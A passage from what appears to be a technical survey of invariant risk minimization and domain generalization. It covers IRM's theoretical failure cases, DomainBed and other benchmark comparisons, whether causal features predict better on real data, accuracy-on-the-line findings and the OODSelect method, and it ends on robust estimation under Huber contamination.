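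This works because nearly all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean. With variance 1, that distance is about √d_e, so slightly larger balls contain almost the entire training set. For 100 changing features and balls of radius √200, or about 14, at most 4 training inputs in a million fall outside, and the predictor is identical to the invariant one on all the others.

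The IRMv1 penalty for this predictor is tiny because it shrinks with the square of the fraction outside the balls. On that fraction, the predictor has a lower error than the invariant one, so it can score better on the overall objective. Telling the two apart from data would take exponentially many samples in d_e.

If a new environment's means are far enough from all the training means, almost all of its inputs land outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM there. If the correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of inputs. REx and other variants of IRM fail under similar constructions. Training environments that covered the whole space of changing features would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well.

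The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective does not rule it out, but not that gradient descent would find it. To implement the predictor, a network would have to learn a rather odd function.

### The two-bit example

Invariance training can also fail with only one changing feature and unlimited data. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape (x₁) and one for colour (x₂). The bits and the label y each take the values 1 and −1, and both labels are equally common. In environment (α, β), x₁ differs from y with probability α, and x₂ differs from y with probability β.

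Two versions of invariant risk minimization (IRM) differ in which classifiers they allow on top of the representation. The full version allows any function, while the linear version allows only linear functions, which amounts to multiplying the network's output by a number. IRMv1 approximates the linear version.

The training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment is (0.1, 0.9). Each predictor is a weighted sum of the two bits, and the loss is half the mean squared error.

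| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss at (0.1, 0.2) | Loss at (0.1, 0.25) | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Linear IRM relies more on colour than ERM does, and its test loss is higher. (Recomputing ERM's test loss from its weights gives 0.30 instead of 0.28, which does not change the ranking.) All three trained predictors still give the answer that the shape suggests, so all are right 90% of the time in the test environment. Linear IRM's loss is higher because it assigns the wrong confidence to its answers.

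The two versions give different results because they impose different requirements. The full version requires that inputs given the same output have the same average label in every environment. The linear version requires only that multiplying all outputs by a constant would not reduce the loss in any environment. When shape and colour agree on the label 1, linear IRM outputs 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape suggests 1 and colour suggests −1, it outputs 0.29, but the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Rescaling cannot correct both errors because the first output is too high and the second is too low. The two errors balance exactly in each environment, so the predictor meets the linear requirement.

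Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied the algebra. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. A predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ passes the linear test if

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

in every environment. Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for another leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. Either w₂ is zero, which gives the shape rule or the zero predictor, or w₁ = 1/(2a) and

w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These extra solutions do not depend on b, so adding more training environments with the same α cannot remove them. They exist only if a² > 1/2, which means shape predicts the wrong label less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST the figure is 25%, so this failure cannot occur there.

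Linear IRM selects the predictor with the lowest training loss among those that satisfy its invariance constraint. In this example, that predictor has a positive weight on colour unless colour predicts the wrong label more than about 28% of the time on average in training. A stronger penalty makes the result worse, because IRMv1 moves from the ERM solution towards the linear IRM solution as λ grows.

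When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, rather than worse. The failure was clearer in a network that processed colour and shape separately, a design closer to the two-bit setting.

The full version of IRM can also select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two equally reliable cues. Each supports an invariant predictor on its own, but the two together do not. IRM selects the second cue because it is present slightly more often than the first in the training environments. In other environments that cue becomes rare, and at worst the predictor does no better than always answering zero. The predictor is still invariant because the cue has the same relationship to the label whenever it appears.

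### Finite samples

With finite data, even an invariant relation will look slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues illustrated this with three environments in which shape predicted the wrong label 25% of the time and colour did so 10, 20 and 30% of the time. Linear IRM found the shape rule. They then changed each rate by at most half a percentage point, so that shape was wrong 24.5, 25.5 and 25.1% of the time. The best weight on shape now differed slightly between environments, and linear IRM returned the zero predictor. With about 7,500 pictures per environment, sampling error in shape's error rate is typically half a percentage point.

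IRMv1 tolerates such noise if λ is moderate, but switches abruptly to the zero predictor if λ is too large. The right λ therefore depends on the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. Arjovsky and colleagues chose their IRM settings for Colored MNIST partly by accuracy in the test environment. When Kamath and colleagues instead selected a network by its training objective, using squared error, its test loss was higher than that of the zero predictor. The original result is therefore weaker evidence that IRM would work without test data.

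### Representations that encode the environment

IRM compares environments only at values of the representation that occur in more than one of them, so there is nothing to compare if a network gives inputs from different environments different representations. Suppose 90% of the animals in one country are cows and 90% in another are camels, and the camera's timestamp reveals the country. A network that reads only the timestamp can predict "cow" with 90% probability in the first country and 10% in the second. No other predictions based on the timestamp alone would be better in either country, so the network satisfies IRM's invariance condition. It is also right 90% of the time, so it is more accurate than a shape detector that is right 75% of the time.

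Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built such a case by adding a third colour to Colored MNIST. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. In one training environment, 90% of the images have label 1, and these are mostly green. In the other, 10% have label 1, and these are mostly blue. Images with label 0 are mostly red in both, so colour carries much information about the environment as well as the label. The parameter ρ is the share of images that have the usual colour for their label and environment. In the test environment, both labels are equally common and most images with label 1 are red.

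| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRM | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with class matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Training on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

IRM's test accuracy falls to about chance but stays well above ERM's. A rule that only infers the environment from the colour would score 35%, so the IRM networks probably retained some information about shape.

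Making both labels equally common within each environment did not help. The environment alone then does not predict the label, but a representation that combines it with the colour still takes entirely different values in each environment. At ρ = 0.9, such a representation predicts the label with 92.5% accuracy in training.

Guo and colleagues' remedy also requires P(Φ|Y) to be the same in every environment. A representation of the timestamp would violate this constraint, because cows in the two countries would have different representations. The remedy raised accuracy by 12 to 13 points at ρ = 0.8 and 0.85, but did not raise it at 0.9. Matching P(Φ|Y) without IRM gave an accuracy of no more than about 30%, so the two constraints have different effects.

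### Keeping less information

Another response is to limit how much information the representation holds about the input. If the shape already determines the label, a network trained with this limit should drop the ground, since encoding it adds information without improving the prediction. *IB-IRM* adds this limit, called an *information bottleneck*, to IRM.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that an information bottleneck helps only if the training environments are diverse enough, for instance because together they contain every combination of core and spurious features. If all the training cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, either the animal or the ground is enough to predict the label. The bottleneck then tends to keep whichever takes less information to represent, which may well be the ground. Vuong and colleagues prove that a classifier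 can be optimal in every environment only if the representation it uses preserves all the information about the core features. Without diverse environments or some other sufficient condition, the smallest representation that works in training loses part of that information.

The experiment used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and held out one style at a time for testing. Raising the bottleneck weight from 1 to 100 reduced accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed (97.7% and 97.5%). The theory assumes that the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. This assumption is false for Colored MNIST, where colour carries information about the noisy label that the shape lacks.

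### How many domains suffice

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study the more general question of how many environments any method would need. They assume that the environments, which they call domains, are random draws from some population, and that at least one available classifier has an acceptable error, say below 30%, in all of them. They assume nothing about causes or about how the domains are related.

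The answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, D. The classifiers *shatter* a set of domains if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some classifier has an error clearly below the threshold in every domain of the first group and above it in every domain of the second. D is the size of the largest set they can shatter. When D is large, good results in the domains already seen are weak evidence of good results in the others.

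One variant of ERM chooses the classifier with the lowest error in its worst training domain. After training on n domains, the share of new domains in which the classifier's error exceeds the threshold is at most of order D(log n)²/n, ignoring a term for the probability that the bound fails. A nearly matching lower bound shows that, in general, no algorithm can do much better.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that D is at most proportional to the VC dimension, a measure of the complexity of a set of classifiers, times a logarithmic factor. For linear classifiers, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. The number of domains needed in the worst case therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, much like Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold. Far fewer domains can be enough when they resemble each other.

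This guarantee is weaker than the one IRM aims for, since it covers most domains from the same population rather than every conceivable domain. In Colored MNIST, the worst-case algorithm would rely on colour rather than shape, as group DRO does. An environment where colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time is consistent with the theorem if such environments are rare or absent in the population.

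### What a few labelled examples add

Some labelled data from the new environment can make up for uncertainty about what is invariant. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) consider a model that predicts skin cancer in a new population of patients. Researchers know the causes of the disease but are unsure whether one symptom has the same relation to it in the old and new populations. They have two candidate sets of features, the causes alone and the causes plus the symptom. They can fit a regression on each set using plentiful data from the old population, then use labelled data from a few new patients to choose between the two regressions.

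Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with M candidates and n labelled examples from the new population. They prove that a suitable procedure succeeds if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about (log M)/n, given enough old data and limits on how much the inputs shift. If the difference is much smaller, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the candidates. Ordinary cross-validation may need a difference of order 1/√n, which for 10,000 examples is 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

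Large causal shifts produce large differences between candidates, so causal knowledge helps most when the new population is very different. The result does not make IRM work in its original setting, where the researcher has no labels from the new environment and no list of candidate features.

### A test that meets the assumptions

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on text. They added shortcuts to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions in three ways: the label determined the shortcut, a hidden common cause influenced both, or selective sampling made them occur together. Each shortcut was strong in both training environments but stronger in one, and pointed to the wrong label at test time. They froze a pretrained language model and trained only a linear layer on top.

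IRM's test accuracy was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points higher than ERM's in all nine combinations. The largest gain, from 14.7% to 72.8%, came when the label determined the shortcut in film descriptions. IRM's in-distribution accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's. Test accuracy tended to be higher when the shortcut's strength differed more between the two environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold helps explain why two environments were enough here. Although the representation has 768 dimensions, only one relation changes by design, so the environments outnumber the changing features. A linear layer also has little ability to imitate invariance the way a nonlinear network can.

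The researchers chose λ by comparing accuracies on shifted data, which a user would not normally have. The results for hidden common causes are also inconsistent. IRM was ahead of ERM by 6.9 to 45.5 points in the main comparison, but ERM was ahead at every value of λ tried in the search.

The same study used an existing correlation in its data, between gender and profession in short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, but never at test time. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. On film reviews, where actors' names were the shortcut, IRM scored 74.5% with a penalty weight of λ = 10, compared with 73.9% for ERM. Raising λ to 100 made the network less sensitive to misleading names but lowered its accuracy to 70.4%.

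### When IRM can be expected to work

IRM is most likely to succeed when few features change, each of them varies across the training environments, and the core features keep the same relation to the label. The study of text shortcuts adds that if a hidden cause affects the label more strongly in one environment than in another, there may be no stable relation to find. If the label produces the text, as a film's genre shapes its description, the label proportions must also stay the same across environments.

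The environments also need to contain similar inputs, or a network can satisfy the test by treating each environment separately. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Kartik Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the inputs overlap substantially. The penalty must also be strong enough to outweigh the shortcut's advantage in training, but not so strong that sampling noise leaves only the zero predictor.

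New environments must also vary in the same way as the training environments. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments in which only the reliability of colour varies up to a certain point, and only the reliability of shape varies beyond it. A network could be trained on infinitely many environments from before that point and still learn a rule that fails after it. They prove that this cannot happen to the full version of IRM if the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that vary, meaning that their behaviour over any small range determines them everywhere. If there are also finitely many possible inputs, almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor.

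These conditions are easiest to meet when someone already suspects a shortcut and can build environments in which its strength differs, but they could then also retrain the last layer on balanced data. When nobody has identified the shortcut, it is hardest to know whether the environments are suitable.

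## Whether invariant and causal features predict better on real data

Nobody can fully check whether a collection of photographs or hospital records meets the conditions IRM needs to succeed. Researchers instead train on data from several sources and measure accuracy on a source left out of training. They call this problem *domain generalization*, where "domain" is another word for environment. By 2020 they had published dozens of methods for it, but had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and amounts of tuning.

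### DomainBed

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped invent IRM, compared nine methods on the same testbed, *DomainBed*, which contains seven image datasets. Two of them, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of altered digits. The others are PACS, VLCS (which combines four photograph collections), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (six styles, from photographs to quick drawings).

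The researchers held out each domain in turn, trained on the others and tested on it. For every method, they tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters (settings such as IRM's penalty weight λ). They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

It is then unclear how to pick one of the 20 settings without data from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules. The first picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and picks the setting that does best on the domains left out. The third uses data from the test domain, which a real user would not have, so they treated its results only as a reference point.

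| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Training domains left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes almost entirely from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's small lead in the last row would become a 1.8-point deficit.

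The Colored MNIST scores are averages over all choices of the held-out environment, so they are not comparable with the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, but they do show how much IRM's success depended on access to test data. When the environment with reversed colours is held out, colour predicts the label well in all the training data. Choosing settings on spare data from the training domains will then favour those at which IRM relies on colour most. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

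Their version of ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and add that other methods might gain from the same improvements.

### Later comparisons

*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a new comparison on four of the same datasets. Like the 2020 study, it chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. Both studies tested CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the representation across domains. CORAL had the highest average of the nine methods in 2020 under this selection rule (67.2%).

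| Dataset | ERM, 2020 | CORAL, 2020 | ERM, 2026 | CORAL, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 86.0% | 83.8% | 83.5% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.4% | 47.2% | 43.8% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% | 39.2% |

CORAL was ahead of ERM on three of the four datasets in 2020 but behind on all four in 2026. ERM's scores differ by at most 2 points between the studies, while CORAL's fell by about 2.5 points on every dataset. The datasets are the same, so the drop probably reflects differences in implementation or tuning, and a lead of a point or so in either study is weak evidence that one method is better. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a larger difference for IRM's penalty. In its reproductions, the information bottleneck alone scored 65.6% on Office-Home and 50.3% on Terra Incognita,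 and adding the penalty lowered both scores by 7.5 points.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that strict invariance can hurt because it restricts which representations a method can use. If P(Φ|Y) must be the same in every training domain, each additional domain can only shrink the set of allowed representations, so the best one left can lose information about the label but not gain any. They tested this with CORAL on rotated and coloured digits, adding domains while keeping the total amount of training data fixed. With a weak matching penalty, accuracy fell from a peak of 72.0% to 69.4% at the largest number of domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

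Their own method divides the last part of the network into six "experts" and matches P(Φ|Y) only between domains that share an expert. It averaged 66.2% on the four datasets, against 61.9% for ERM with the same pretrained network. On PACS, the divided network scored 89.1% without matching, 87.1% with matching across all domains and 90.9% with selective matching. So some methods now beat ERM on these datasets, and partial invariance may be more useful than full invariance. But a better pretrained network also raised ERM's average from 59.8% to 61.9%, equal to the best average among the other methods on the older network.

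ERM has also done well elsewhere. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several studies that found it hard to beat, including one in which a better-tuned version, ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations such as video with sound, and call the gains over ERM marginal. That seems a little harsh, since the best method scored 78.2% in diagnosing motor faults and ERM scored 69.9%. But the rankings do not carry over from one task to another. The method that did best at recognising actions in kitchen videos from picture and sound came last on the motors, slightly behind ERM.

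### Causal features in tables of personal data

These image benchmarks do not test the causal idea directly, since nobody can say which pixels cause a label. In a table of personal data, each column has a meaning, and an expert can often say whether it influences the target. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt used such tables for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

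For each task, they sorted the features using published research and expert advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The arguably causal features include these, plus features that plausibly affect the target and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. Anti-causal features are effects of the target. In the diabetes prediction task, where people are grouped into domains by race, the causal features include education and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

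They then trained many kinds of models, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, on each set of features and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than those that used only causal features, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. Their accuracy also dropped no more out-of-distribution than that of the causal models. The arguably causal features did better than the strictly causal ones, and adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy. The researchers could run IRM and REx on only eight tasks because the others had too few training domains. These methods typically did about as well as standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features.

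It is unsurprising that the causal models did worse at predicting deaths in hospital, since the causal set for that task has five features and the full table has 7,491. But the wider set, with 1,445 features, also did worse than the full table. Reclassifying single features did not change the conclusions.

Nastl and Hardt point out that the result is consistent with causal theory. Even when its assumptions hold, the theory guarantees only that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes in the other variables. When the changes are mild, another predictor can be much better.

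The farm example from the discussion of invariant causal prediction shows how large a shift can be before using an effect of the target makes predictions worse than using its cause alone. Predicting grass from rain alone gave an error variance of 10, and predicting it from rain and milk gave 0.91. Suppose milk yields are noisier in a new region, with noise variance v instead of 1. The error variance of the second rule becomes (10 + 100v)/121, so the farmer still predicts better by including milk, an effect of grass, until v reaches 12.

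### A reply on behalf of causality

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the chosen causal features were often unstable. They examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models, using Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relation to the target changes between domains. In the income data, place of birth and race counted as causal but had some of the largest changes. In the data on public health insurance, the same was true of age and of difficulties with memory or sight. Many non-causal features hardly changed, so a model that could also use them could be expected to predict better.

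They suggest that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured factors affected both the features and the target, but neither is needed to explain the result. In causal theory, the target should be stable given all its causes together, but its relation to one true cause alone can change. If age and income both affect whether people have public insurance, the link between age and insurance can change simply because incomes differ between states.

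Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a target

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise of variance 1

where x is the causal feature and r is a list of features they call non-causal. They trained with s = 1. When s was still 1 at test time, the model with all features did better, and when s changed to −1, the model with only x did better. This was bound to happen, and r is an odd stand-in for non-causal features because it helps to produce y. The equation is still useful for finding the point at which the ranking changes. If b·r has mean zero and variance V and is independent of x, the error is 1 + s²V with x alone and 1 + (1−s)²V with all features. These are equal at s = ½. The extra features therefore have to lose more than half their effect before leaving them out is worthwhile.

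The reply explains the result convincingly, but it does not support the advice to select causal features. Nastl and Hardt selected features as a careful practitioner would, from published research and without knowing the new domain. If that procedure often yields unstable features, practitioners who follow it will often get them too. The plots that reveal the instability compare the training domains with the test domains, so nobody could have used them beforehand. The reply does establish that causal and stable features differ in practice, because important causes are often missing from the data and because effects can be stable too. It also leaves open the possibility that causal features would predict better under larger shifts. Nastl and Hardt ask the proponents of causal methods to find real datasets where this happens.

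### Accuracy on the line

A regularity across models seems to weaken the case for invariance further. If a researcher trains hundreds of different networks on the same data and plots each one's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, the points lie close to a rising straight line on many benchmarks. John Miller and colleagues named this pattern *accuracy on the line* in 2021.

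The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The pattern holds if there are a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that every model satisfies

|probit(in-distribution accuracy) − a · probit(out-of-distribution accuracy)| ≤ ε

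With a = 2, for example, a network that is right on 84% of familiar pictures would be right on about 69% of unfamiliar ones, and raising its accuracy on familiar pictures to 97.7% would raise its accuracy on unfamiliar ones to 84%. All the networks lose accuracy under the shift, but the network that is most accurate on familiar pictures is still the most accurate on unfamiliar ones.

If spurious features were a serious problem, some of the points should lie along a falling line, because a network that learns to use the grass should gain accuracy on data like its training data and lose it on shifted data. Many researchers therefore took the rising line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Teney, Lin and colleagues found exceptions in 2023, with falling lines on several real datasets.

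### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are at fault. A test of robustness to spurious features must include a change that makes relying on them harmful. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the test domain.

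An invariant predictor can still lose to ERM when a spurious correlation weakens. Suppose a detector of animal shapes is right 75% of the time, and the ground matches the animal in 90% of the training pictures, independently of the detector's errors. The most accurate rule in training follows the ground and is right 90% of the time. In a new country where the ground matches in 80% of pictures, this rule is right 80% of the time and still beats the shape detector. The shape detector wins only where the ground matches in fewer than 75% of pictures. On a benchmark built from the country with 80%, ERM would score higher and invariance would look useless, even though the spurious correlation had changed.

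Salaudeen and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions. They also audited widely used datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a summary of the work, says the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, a second benchmark collection. It contrasts them with chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat the condition. A network that relies on the tube will score well on such images but miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

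If this is right, the tie between ERM and IRM on most of DomainBed is little evidence of how robust either method is to shortcuts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noticed part of the problem themselves. They wrote that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image. They also doubted that we should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons.

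However, the argument does not show that invariance methods would win on better benchmarks. Colored MNIST contains the kind of reversal that Salaudeen and colleagues ask for, yet IRM did no better than ERM there when its settings were chosen using only held-out data from the training domains. The audit also does not measure how often harmful reversals occur in practice. Following the recommendation to prefer datasets without the line will test methods more sharply, but it will also make harmful shortcuts look more common than they are. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking to natural interventions, such as a pandemic, for suitable datasets.

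### Subsets where the line reverses

The second challenge is that accuracy on new data can rise with in-distribution accuracy on average, yet fall on a subset of the data. Suppose the first of two networks is 80% accurate in-distribution and the second 90%. On 77% of the test pictures from a new domain, the first is 70% accurate and the second 68%. On the remaining pictures, they are 50% and 80% accurate. Overall, the first scores 65% and the second 71%, so the second looks more robust even though it is worse on most of the pictures.

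Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called *OODSelect* that finds such subsets without a description of what the pictures contain. They train hundreds or thousands of networks on the same data, varying the architecture, pretraining and hyperparameters, and record each network's in-distribution accuracy and which out-of-distribution examples it classifies correctly. Then they look for the set of S out-of-distribution examples on which accuracy correlates most negatively with in-distribution accuracy across the networks.

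Trying every subset is impossible, so they give each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The examples are selected with one set of networks and the final correlation is measured with another, so each subset is tested on networks that were not used to choose it.

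The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation below −0.3, their threshold for a falling line. The two Camelyon rows are for different hospitals.

| Dataset | Networks trained | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
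| VLCS | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, where the task is to detect any of a set of conditions, the correlation is 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. For Terra Incognita, it is 0.89 over all images and −0.77 over a subset of 1,000. The animals in that subset tend to be partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The excluded images look more like the training data, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight.

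Several checks suggest that this flexible search would not find a negative correlation in just any data. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that networks most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method does more than collect hard or mislabelled pictures. Negative correlations also appeared when the networks used for selection and testing came from different architecture families, although their strength changed. The small subset for PACS also suggests that the search fails where there is little to find.

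A correlation of −0.60 means that better networks tend to do worse on the subset, but it does not measure whether they do worse by ten points or by half a point. The method also does not identify the feature responsible. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could check medical records, and found that one category of conditions around the lungs was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The share of healthy images was almost the same in both, so the subset is not just a collection of images with one label. For the other image datasets, they asked language and vision models to describe the difference and got unreliable answers. A spurious feature is a plausible cause, but so is any other trade-off in which learning the majority of cases better makes a network worse on a minority that became a majority in the new hospital.

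### Broad pretraining

The negative correlation between the two accuracies also disappeared when Salaudeen and colleagues tested large vision-language models without training them on these datasets. On the selected subsets, the correlation was between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets of pictures may be equally unfamiliar to such a model, or the model may have seen both in training.

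A network that has learned from a wide range of images can do well in a new domain without any special objective. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a method that looks for causal features raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three DomainBed datasets. But on PACS with photographs held out, fine-tuning all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network gave 95.0% accuracy with this method, 95.1% with ERM and 95.2% with IRM. ImageNet consists of photographs, so the pretrained network already handled the held-out domain well. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares recent methods with a linear probe across many pretrained networks. On networks where the probe did well, the other methods often scored only slightly higher than the probe, or lower.

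Broad pretraining undermines tests of whether features survive a shift, just as leaked test items do. Web images used for pretraining probably include many sketches, perhaps even DomainBed's own test images, so a pretrained network's accuracy on sketches is poor evidence of how it will handle something new. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about ordinary ImageNet pretraining.

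*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways around the problem for CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web. The first was to fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and test it on 33 other datasets, each scored by how much it differs from ImageNet. Accuracy after fine-tuning was lower on datasets with higher scores (correlation −0.76). The score averages how unusual the images are and how unusual the class names are. The image part alone had a correlation of −0.10 with accuracy, and the class part alone −0.61. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unfamiliar classes, which is a different problem from recognising familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

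Second, they made CLIP "unlearn" DomainNet. They trained it so that a classifier could not distinguish its representations of DomainNet images from those of random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Compared with a copy that had only the ordinary training, accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.0% on DomainNet's clip art and from 57.2% to 45.5% on its sketches. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%, so the procedure did some general damage. A network trained to confuse sketches with noise may also be worse at sketches than one that has never seen any, so the drop is not a good estimate of how much CLIP's robustness depends on having seen the test domains. A better test would be to pretrain CLIP again without those domains, but this is very expensive for a model of its size. Son and colleagues cite one study that retrained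 CLIP on cleaner data and found lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

Son and colleagues also found that forcing CLIP's whole representation to be the same across domains gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. They suspect this destroys useful features from pretraining. Their alternative keeps information about the domain in the representation and discourages only its use in the final decision. It trains the network to represent the style of an image more clearly, but pushes the part that chooses the class to be uncorrelated with the style. This method did about as well as other fine-tuning methods on datasets close to ImageNet and significantly better on distant ones.

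## What unrelated and adversarial training data do to features

A network can also go wrong because some of its training examples came from the wrong source. In Huber's model, a share ε of the training examples comes from some other distribution Q. The harm these examples do depends on what the learner computes from the data, and the simplest case is computing an average.

If 1% of the points in a large sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 are moved to 100, the mean moves by about 1. If they are moved to a million, it moves by about 10,000, so a small group of bad points can put the mean anywhere. The median is the value m with half of all the points below it. Since the bad points all lie above it, 0.99·F(m) = 0.5, where F(m) is the share of clean points below m, so m is about 0.013. Moving the bad points further out doesn't change the median, because only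 the side of it they lie on matters.

### Contamination in many dimensions

Taking the median of each coordinate separately lets small errors add up, and a representation can have thousands of coordinates. If each of d coordinates is off by 0.013, the whole vector is off by 0.013√d, or about 1.3 when d is 10,000. The unavoidable error is only of order ε, here about 0.01, whatever the dimension.

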